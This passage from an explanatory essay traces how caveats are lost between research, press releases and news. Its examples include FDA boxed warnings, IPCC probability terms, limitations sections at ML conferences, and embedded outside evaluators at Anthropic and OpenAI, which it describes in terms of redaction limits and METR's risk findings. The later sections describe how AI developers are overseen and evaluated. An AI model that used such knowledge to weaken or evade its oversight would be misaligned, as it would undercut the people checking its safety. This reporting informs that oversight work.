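| Feature of the news | Assigned the change v not assigned | Release had the feature v did not |
|---|---|---|
| Headline fits the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
| Main claim fits the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
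| States whether the study can show cause | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |

In the middle column, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. For statements about cause, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.91 to 2.6, so the suggestions may have had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

The two comparisons differ mainly because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many offices had already written a statement about cause before receiving any suggestion, and offices rejected 45 of the 111 statements that the researchers proposed. Adams and colleagues estimate that 40 per cent of the releases assigned a statement had one when published, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. If a fifth of stories repeat a release's statement and almost none add their own, that difference of 23 percentage points would produce a difference of only about 5 points in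 the news, which is what the trial found. This arithmetic is rough because the estimates adjust for differences between press offices. The unadjusted count for the releases assigned a statement was much higher, at 114 of 159.

Only the randomized comparison directly supports a causal claim, because random assignment made the groups similar apart from the suggestions. In the other comparison, press offices and scientists decided which releases had a statement. They may have been most likely to include one when a study's weakness was obvious, and journalists might have mentioned an obvious weakness anyway. But if that were the main reason the statements appeared in the news, some journalists should also have mentioned weaknesses that the release left out, and they almost never did. The statements in the releases therefore probably led journalists to include them in the news, although the trial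 did not establish this.

Even when the release included a statement about whether the study could show cause, four out of five stories left it out. The 2016 study found that nearly half of stories kept a caveat, but the trial counted only statements about what the study's design could show. Most of these statements were in the body of the release, and Adams and colleagues think journalists would have kept more of them if they had been in quotations.

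Distance is a good explanation for a missing caveat when the release had none, since the journalist may never have seen one. It cannot explain why journalists left out a caveat that was in the release, unless they stopped reading before they reached it. In interviews for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* (2015), Samuel, Williams and Gardner found that press officers cared whether a release had a caveat, but not necessarily where it was. Journalists have often pointed out that few people read to the end of a news story, so researchers in studies like these may count a caveat in the last paragraph as kept even though hardly anyone sees it.

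### Whether caveats cost coverage

Press officers may leave out caveats because they fear that journalists will ignore a cautious release. The Cardiff studies give little support to this fear. In the 2016 data, 63 per cent of releases with a caveat about cause got coverage, compared with 47 per cent of those without. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48 per cent with and 56 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the trial, journalists covered 53 per cent of the releases assigned a statement about cause and 56 per cent of the others. That difference was not significant either, but a small loss of coverage remains possible.

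Schat and colleagues studied 129 press releases from Dutch universities. They found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage and that releases with caveats got slightly less coverage, according to *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019). That paper's own study of British releases from 2014 and 2015 found no significant advantage for exaggeration.

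Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, report that readers of a story with a caveat thought the researchers were less confident in their findings, but found the story just as interesting. In one experiment, a more appealing topic raised interest by 10 points out of 100, while a caveat changed it by less than one point. They also asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to decide which of a set of releases deserved a story. Caveats made no detectable difference to the students' decisions, though working journalists may judge differently. The students sometimes gave the caveat as a reason for rejecting a release, but only 17 of the 323 reasons they gave for decisions on releases with caveats concerned the caveat.

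If the British results are right, many press officers have left out caveats expecting a benefit they did not get. That expectation is still an incentive in the sense used here, but evidence could remove it.

### Press offices after the first study

The 2014 study drew a lot of attention from press officers. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they had changed their practice by comparing releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015, just after the study appeared. The releases came from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*, which had published the 2014 study. The share that presented a correlation as causal fell from 28 to 13 per cent.

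The study probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The rate in 2011 had been 19 per cent, so 2014 may have been a bad year, as Bratton and colleagues acknowledge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) also found a slight decline in this kind of exaggeration over about ten years. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, they used a language model to compare 16,431 releases with the conclusions of the underlying papers, and found exaggeration in 22 per cent of the releases.

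In the news, exaggerated causal claims fell from 30 to 20 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues calculated that even if journalists were simply following the releases, the expected fall was only from about 30 to 22 per cent, which their sample of 322 stories was too small to detect reliably. These figures do not cover caveats, which did become more common in press releases. Over 30 per cent of the releases on observational studies that press offices drafted for the trial had a caveat about cause before anyone suggested one, compared with under 10 per cent in 2014 and 2015.

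### When the press office belongs to the seller

Drug companies' press releases are a closer parallel to AI companies' announcements than university releases are, because universities usually have nothing to sell to the people who read about their research. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* (Kuriya, Schneid and Bell, 2008) examined 235 releases issued in 2005 by ten of the best-selling drug companies. Only 13, or 6 per cent, mentioned a limitation of the study, although 76 per cent mentioned harms or side effects. The 6 per cent is not directly comparable with the Cardiff figures, because two-thirds of these releases described randomised trials, which need no caveat about correlation. Kuriya and colleagues did not examine news coverage based on the releases.

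Companies' press releases about drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has refused to approve provide stronger evidence of incentive. The FDA explains its reasons in a letter to the company, and for years it generally kept these letters confidential. Lurie and colleagues, who had access to the letters, compared them with the press releases. The releases matched only 93 of the FDA's 687 points, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation. Some of the other points may have been too technical for a press release, but the companies were hardly more likely to disclose a point about safety (22 of 150). When the FDA required a new trial, the companies failed to mention it 40 per cent of the time, according to the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network.

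These were a regulator's objections, not caveats that the drug's makers had published. The companies had the letters and could have reported a demand for a new trial in one sentence, so neither distance from the source nor the need to be brief explains the omissions well. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters, and that September it announced that it would release future ones promptly after sending them. Journalists can now check a company's account against the FDA's.

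### AI announcements

AI companies often publish a system card, which resembles the paper in this chain. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes the cards published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and calls the section on known weaknesses perhaps the most useful part for adopters. But the company that writes the card also writes the announcement and sells the product, and no journal has reviewed the card.

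Searches of research databases found no study that compares AI press releases or system cards with the resulting news in the way the Cardiff group did. The closest work covers only part of that comparison. Bunz and Braghieri (2022), in *The AI doctor will see you now*, analysed 365 news articles about medical AI from 1980 to 2019 and found that they tended to present it as outperforming human experts. The study did not include press releases, so the exaggeration could have started with either the companies or the journalists. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes a claim that a translation system was as accurate as human translators. Outside researchers soon showed that this did not hold for whole documents, but press material still featured the study behind the claim prominently.

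Some of the Cardiff results probably apply to AI. A journalist with an hour to cover a new model is likely to rely on the announcement, so a weakness that appears only on page 90 of the system card will probably not reach the news. But journalists can try a chatbot themselves, which they cannot do with a study of vitamin D. Coverage of METR also shows that reporters sometimes put a new limit in a headline, though METR does not sell the models it tests.

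The finding that caveats do not reduce coverage is less likely to persuade an AI company than a university to include them. Bott and colleagues found that caveats left readers just as interested but made the researchers seem less confident. A university can accept that, but a company that wants customers to trust its product may not.

A study of AI announcements could check which weaknesses listed in a sample of system cards appear in the announcements and then in the news. It would need to record how serious each weakness is, since a 200-page card contains many that are too minor for an announcement. It could also include models from universities and non-profits, to see whether developers that are not selling a product keep more of their caveats.

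## Drug warnings, calibrated wording and compulsory limitations sections

The press offices in the Cardiff trial could reject a caveat, and often did. Other institutions have tried to remove that choice. The US government makes drug companies print certain warnings, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, and some AI conferences reject papers without a limitations section. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators publish findings about them. None of these arrangements guarantees that the person who uses a drug, a forecast or a model will see the caveats.

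### Boxed warnings on prescription drugs

A boxed warning is the most prominent warning the FDA can require for a prescription drug. It covers risks that may lead to death or serious injury. Federal rules place it inside a border at the start of the full prescribing information, under a heading in capitals that includes the word "WARNING". A summary of up to 20 lines goes in the highlights on the first page.

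The FDA can require the box when it approves a drug or at any time afterwards. Under a 2007 law, it notifies the company of the new risk, and the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If they can't agree, the FDA can order the change.

The warning also passes to copies of the drug because generic versions must, with few exceptions, carry the same labelling as the original brand. Licences with pass-on clauses on Hugging Face have a similar aim, but uploaders decide whether to comply, while a generic drug needs FDA approval before it can be sold. For drugs with the warning, companies also may not run reminder advertisements, which name a drug without saying what it is for and can normally leave out its risks.

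But the box is in a document for doctors, who can write a prescription without opening it. The box isn't normally on the bottle the patient takes home.

Estimates of how often doctors ignore boxed warnings depend on what researchers count. In *Adherence to Black Box Warnings for Prescription Medications in Outpatients*, Lasser, Seger and colleagues (2006) examined the records of 324,548 patients who received medication from Boston-area practices in 2002. They found that 0.7 per cent received a prescription that violated a boxed warning, and fewer than 1 per cent of those came to harm as a result. But many of these patients were not taking any drug with a boxed warning, so the 0.7 per cent figure makes compliance look better than it was.

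Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, studied people taking cisapride, a heartburn medicine that could cause fatal heart rhythms in some patients. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about it. In the year before the change, 26, 30 and 60 per cent of users at the three study sites had a condition or another prescription that ruled the drug out. In the year after, the figures were 24, 28 and 58 per cent. The company stopped marketing the drug in the United States in 2000.

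Doctors seem to follow some kinds of warning much better than others. *FDA Drug Prescribing Warnings* (Wagner, Chan and colleagues, 2006) covered about 930,000 members of ten health plans. Doctors rarely prescribed pregnant women drugs that must never be taken in pregnancy. But when a boxed warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, they started about half of the treatments without one. Avoiding a drug takes no extra time, while a test has to be ordered, carried out and read. Here too, preconditions were followed less reliably, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest.

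Some boxed warnings have clearly coincided with a change in prescribing. In 2005 the FDA warned that newer antipsychotics increased the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. *Impact of FDA Black Box Advisory on Antipsychotic Medication Use* (Dorsey, Rabbani and colleagues, 2010) found that use of these drugs fell by 19 per cent among people with dementia over the next year, while overall use fell by 2 per cent. The fall was largest in the group the warning covered, so a general change in prescribing habits is an unlikely explanation.

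### When a warning reaches too far

The boxed warning on antidepressants is the most disputed case. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials in children and adolescents. About 4 per cent of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA ordered a boxed warning, extended it to young adults in 2007, and advised doctors to watch new patients closely.

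After the FDA warned of the risk of suicidality in children taking SSRIs, doctors prescribed fewer of the drugs but did not monitor patients as often as the agency recommended. Morrato, Libby and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Provider Contact After FDA Advisory on Risk of Pediatric Suicidality With SSRIs*, found that fewer than 5 per cent of patients had as many appointments as the FDA recommended, and that the advice made no real difference to how often patients were seen.

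Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, estimated that by the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31 per cent below its previous trend among adolescents and 24 per cent below among young adults. It was also 14.5 per cent below trend among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. So the restriction to young people was lost as the warnings, or the news about them, spread.

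The same study found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22 per cent among adolescents and 34 per cent among young adults. Lu and colleagues treated these as a sign of suicide attempts and suggested that people were going without treatment they needed. Catherine Barber and colleagues replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of attempts and that other data showed no increase. Suicide deaths did not change in Lu and colleagues' data. The harm is therefore uncertain, but the fall in use among older adults shows that a prominent caveat can be over-applied as well as ignored.

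Boxed warnings can also come late. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, followed 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999. About a tenth later acquired a boxed warning or left the market, and half of the new warnings took more than seven years to appear.

Drug warnings can be revised. The FDA gave the smoking-cessation drug varenicline a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects in 2009, then removed it in 2016 after a trial with about 8,000 people found no significant increase in such effects. Because the FDA controls the wording, it can withdraw a warning from every label with a single decision, whereas no one can correct every copy of a misquoted cut-off that way.

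### Likelihood terms in climate reports

The IPCC summarises climate research for governments. Its authors may not use words such as "likely" however they please. Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010), in a guidance note for the panel's authors, set out this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
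| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). They rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The reports print the terms in italics, and a footnote to the summary for policymakers gives the percentages. Other scientists review the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary line by line.

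Here the caveat is part of the claim. A careless author can leave out a separate paragraph on uncertainty without changing the finding, but has to rewrite the finding to remove "likely". The fixed scale also makes revisions visible. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it judged it extremely likely that human influence was the main cause. In 2021 it dropped the qualifier and called human influence on warming unequivocal. This is the loss of modality that Latour and Woolgar described, but here anyone can look up when each change happened and what evidence the panel gave.

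The ranges overlap, so an author can call something with a 95 per cent probability "likely" without breaking the rules. Cautious authors may prefer the wider term, and a reader can't tell whether they chose it out of caution or because they doubted the finding.

### What readers take the words to mean

The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). They gave 223 volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed widely from the official scale, even when they had the scale in front of them, and were generally too close to 50 per cent.

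The error can matter a good deal. An official who reads that a flood defence is "very likely" to hold, and takes this to mean 70 per cent, will believe the chance of failure is 30 per cent, at least three times what the author meant.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Everyone read eight sentences using "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Some saw only the words and could consult the scale, as a reader of an IPCC report can. Others saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Including the numbers in the sentence brought people's answers closer to the official ranges and helped them tell the terms apart, across countries and languages.

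*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012), an earlier experiment with American adults, found that people interpreted the words partly according to their politics and their views on climate change. The numbers helped regardless of those views.

Some of the pull towards 50 per cent may come from the test itself. When the right answer lies between 90 and 100, almost any careless answer is too low, so inattentive people pull the average towards the middle. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because putting numbers beside the words consistently improved the answers. Even with the numbers, many people's answers fell outside the official range.

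These are the best experiments on any of the four arrangements, because Budescu and colleagues varied the wording and measured what readers understood. The remedy adds only a few characters per sentence. Yet the IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers still gave the scale in a footnote, a format that had worked less well in the experiments.

A journalist who quotes the report may not include the footnote. Collins and Nerlich (2016), in *How certain is 'certain'?*, examined about 1,900 English-language news articles about the IPCC's 2013 report. Only about one in seven conveyed that the panel was using a deliberate scale. In the rest, any "likely" that remained would have had its ordinary meaning, which varies from reader to reader. A citation audit that only searched for the word would count this caveat as kept.

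### Limitations sections at machine-learning conferences

Researchers often say little about the limitations of their work when they are not required to. Ioannidis (2007) searched 400 articles from leading and open-access journals for *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*, and found that 17 per cent used at least one word referring to a limitation of the work.

Since 2022, the main conferences on language technology, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, have required papers to include a section headed "Limitations" between the conclusion and the references. The organisers reject papers without one before review. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, so lack of space is no reason to leave out a caveat. Authors also complete a checklist on matters such as the data they used and the risks of their work.

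NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a looser rule. Its 2025 instructions required every paper to include a checklist, and one of the questions was whether the paper discussed its limitations. Authors could answer no if they gave a reason, and doing so did not mean rejection, though leaving out the checklist did. The conference told reviewers not to penalise authors for honesty about limitations.

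That instruction addresses a real fear. For *REAL ML* (2022), Smith, Amershi and colleagues worked with 30 researchers to develop exercises for identifying limitations. The researchers described being unsure what counts as a limitation and worrying that reviewers would use an honest list against them. An author with that worry has a reason to list harmless limitations, such as limited computing power, and leave out the one that might get the paper rejected.

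Checklists can change what authors report. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist at language-technology conferences. After the checklist was introduced, authors reported more details, such as their settings and how much computing they had used. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, perhaps because better papers had more to report. Even so, this link gives every author a reason to tick "yes". The checklist concerned whether others could repeat the work, so the result supports compulsory limitations sections only by analogy.

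Software may help with checking. At NeurIPS in 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with their paper. More than 70 per cent of the authors who responded found it useful, though they had volunteered to use it. The team also showed that an author could get a better assessment by inventing justifications without changing the paper. A conference that relied on such a tool would reward authors for how they worded the checklist.

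Stock phrases are hard to judge because some state real limits on where a finding applies. "We tested only English" could appear in thousands of papers, but a developer working in Thai needs to know it. "Future work could explore larger models" is just as common but states no such limit. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to ask what a reader should avoid doing after reading each sentence.

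No published study appears to have tracked whether later papers repeat the limitations stated in these sections. A researcher could do this fairly easily, because a program can find the sections by their standard heading, and citations show which later papers to check. For now, we know that the rule leads papers to include limitations sections, but not whether it keeps the caveats from being lost.

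The rule requiring a limitations section doesn't apply to the abstract, which is all that many readers see. The InstructGPT paper's abstract, for example, omits the limit on whose preferences the model followed, and a compulsory section near the references would not have added it to the abstract.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

All the arrangements so far depend on someone stating the limit. An AI company may not know its model's most important weakness, or may not want to publish it. An outside evaluator can report it instead, if the company lets the evaluator test the model and publish the results.

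In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August 2026 report. Until recently, the terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions but made small changes after hearing from the company. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

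On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic said that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it wanted evaluators to see that information and share reasoned conclusions.

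Three weeks later METR published two documents that show what this means in practice. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR put this qualification, which a company has a reason to omit, in bold at the top of the review.

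The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

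"Narrow" therefore describes the reasons for redaction, not the amount of evidence removed. METR says its terms include a right to redact "any non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself increase the risk. But outsiders can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

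The right to disclose redactions still matters, because without a strict version of it, readers may not learn that details were removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with AI companies in which the evaluators decided case by case whether a removed detail was relevant enough to mention. Several interesting details that supported their main claims were removed without any note in the text. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the pilot's design, including a "silent exit option" for participants.

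METR has still criticised Anthropic despite that dependence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, it objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. A lack of veto would have mattered more if Anthropic had tried to suppress such reviews, but there is no public sign so far that it did.

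### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said OpenAI would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

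The assessors have published some of their terms, which differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. The non-profit can examine at least one internal-only model, along with documents such as safety cases, but can't publish results about such models. This matters because an internal model may be more capable than any public one, and staff can run into its faults long before release. OpenAI decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

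Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo considers its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

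This last term could filter out caveats that never get into documents. The quants who distrusted the Gaussian copula, for example, told MacKenzie and Spears so in interviews. Under Apollo's terms, Apollo could report an engineer's private doubt about a monitoring system only if the engineer's employer confirmed it or Apollo found separate proof.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire does plan to publish some of them.

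The funding also differs. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's work, although Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

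It is too early to say whether these arrangements work. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. Outsiders can't yet know how often OpenAI will ask for a delay, or how long the delays will be. METR has published under Anthropic's new terms for only a few weeks, and it agreed with Anthropic on the central question of whether the risk was low. The harder test would be a finding, shortly before launch, that a model was too dangerous to release.

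Safety standards may also have to wait for better science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check. Cotra worried that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. On that view, heavy redaction reduces today's readers' trust and also deprives other researchers of the evidence they would need to improve the methods.

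### Using a practice without meeting its limit

All four arrangements allow a user to proceed without encountering the limit. Clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, and its boxed warning used to come with a stronger safeguard. When the drug went on sale in the United States in 1990, pharmacists could dispense it only after a recent blood test, a rule known as "no blood, no drug".

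| Arrangement | What carries the limit | Who enforces it | How someone can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Prescribing information for the brand and its generic copies | The FDA | A doctor prescribes from memory |
| IPCC likelihood terms | The sentence that states the finding | Authors, reviewers and governments | A reader gives "likely" its everyday meaning |
| Limitations section | The paper | Conference organisers | A reader stops at the abstract, or just runs the code |
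| Outside evaluation | A separate report | The company's agreement with the evaluator | A customer uses the model without reading the report |
| Clozapine blood test, until 2025 | Permission to dispense the drug | Pharmacists and a patient registry | Not through an ordinary pharmacy that followed the rule |

*Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld and colleagues, 1998) covers the first five years of the registry, which the manufacturer ran. Among 99,502 patients, 382 developed the most dangerous form of the blood disorder and 12 died of it. Earlier rates implied 995 cases and up to 149 deaths, but those rates may have been too high, and the study had no comparison group. Still, Wagner and colleagues found that doctors skipped about half of the tests that other boxed warnings recommended but did not make compulsory. The clozapine rule, like the Basel Committee's capital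 multiplier, could affect someone who had never read the warning.

The programme also burdened patients, who had to give blood every week at first. A missed test or a clerical error could interrupt a treatment that often works when nothing else has. In 2025 the FDA ended the requirement to report test results before dispensing, judging that the programme was no longer necessary and was keeping patients from the drug. The boxed warning remains and the FDA still recommends the tests, but doctors and patients can now skip them, as they can skip recommended tests for other drugs.

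Weaker arrangements have drawbacks too, mostly because they demand attention. Many hospitals show warnings on screen as a doctor prescribes. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of such systems and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. But a doctor who dismisses 20 irrelevant alerts in a morning may well dismiss an important one too.

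Outside evaluation is the easiest of the four for a user to miss, because the report isn't attached to the model. A programmer who builds an application on Claude has no reason to see METR's doubts about an early-warning threshold. The report may be more useful to regulators, journalists and rival companies, who can put pressure on Anthropic before the next model reaches that programmer. They can do so only if the report appears in time. A boxed warning that took seven years still applied to a drug people were taking, but AI companies replace their models within months, so after even a short delay the report could cover a model that few people still use.
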